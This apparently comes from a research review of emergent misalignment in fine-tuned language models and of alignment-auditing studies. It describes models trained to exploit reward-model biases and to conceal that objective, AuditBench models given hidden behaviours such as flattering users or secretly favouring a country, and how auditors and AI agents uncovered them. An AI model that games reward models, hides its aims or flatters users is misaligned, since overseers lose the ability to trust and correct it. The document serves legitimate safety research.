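Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B are the most informative cases because their behaviour became much worse while their ability scores hardly changed. Similar training on good responses to the same prompts had almost no effect on behaviour, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the test questions explain the change. In Ministral-3-14B, some of the apparent misalignment may come from lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the training method adjusted only some parts of its unusual architecture.

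These results are good evidence that a model's conduct can change without a similar change in its knowledge. They don't show that conduct and knowledge depend on separate parts of the model, since fine-tuning adjusted weights throughout the network. The ability tests also covered only a small part of what the models know. Most models became less coherent, and the researchers had to exclude incoherent responses when measuring behaviour. Two of the eight behaviours, making things up and agreeing with users' mistakes, could increase simply because a model had forgotten facts.

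The different kinds of bad behaviour were harder to separate, because a dataset on one subject usually affected several of them, though not always the same ones. Many earlier studies measured misalignment with a single rate, based on eight questions from Betley and colleagues. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Different training therefore seems to produce different mixtures of bad behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a single malicious goal.

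The original questions can also miss changes entirely. Averaged over the eight models, the misalignment rate on these questions was 0% after training on insecure code, compared with 18% after training on incorrect financial advice. Yet the insecure code still increased discrimination ($\Delta = 0.18$). Insecure code evidently doesn't affect every model as much as it affected GPT-4o, at least with the relatively light training that Domingues and colleagues used.

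### Searching for a planted objective

In all these experiments, researchers infer a model's aims from its responses or activations without knowing for certain what the aims are. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained a model to have a particular objective and to hide it, then challenged teams of researchers to discover the objective.

The objective was to please reward models, which are networks that score responses during training as a substitute for human judgement. Reward models have biases, and a language model can get higher scores by exploiting them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

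1. They trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to prefer responses that exploited these biases, but left out five of them.
3. They trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

The first stage mostly supplies knowledge and the second mostly supplies an aim. After the second stage, the model also exploited the five biases left out of that stage more often than before. We would expect this if the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and applied it to facts from the first stage, but not if it had learned only a separate habit for each bias.

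The separation isn't complete, though. The model already exploited some biases after reading the documents, before anyone had trained it to. The result also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to copy high-scoring responses, it exploited the five omitted biases less than before.

A further test used biases that the model had never encountered in training. The researchers described a new preference in a news article in the prompt and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that aimed to please reward models should follow the preference more often when it was attributed to one. In the original model, which Marks and colleagues based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, training increased the difference between the two cases by 11 percentage points. In Llama, the increase was small and uncertain. Llama may therefore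 have learned something closer to "do the strange things described in those documents" than to a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature in Llama's activations that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read documents about the biases. This feature might connect the model's knowledge of the biases with its tendency to exploit them. But it was also active on text about chemistry and technology, and its activity alone doesn't show that it influences the model's behaviour.

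In the original challenge, several of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt using AI agents as investigators. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and using tools that read activations were both important. The objective was therefore recoverable, but mostly using information from outside the model. Success also meant describing the objective correctly, not finding where the network stores it or replacing it.

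How easily an objective can be recovered can depend on how the model acquired it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% using a tool in which another model wrote varied pieces of text for the trained model to continue.

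Tools that read or edit activations were less useful, and how much they helped depended on how the model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had relatively weak training in concealment, but changed it by less than one percentage point on models that had learned from example conversations. Real models are more likely to acquire unwanted aims from examples and rewards than from documents that describe those aims, so the gain on document-trained models may make these tools look more useful than they would be in practice.
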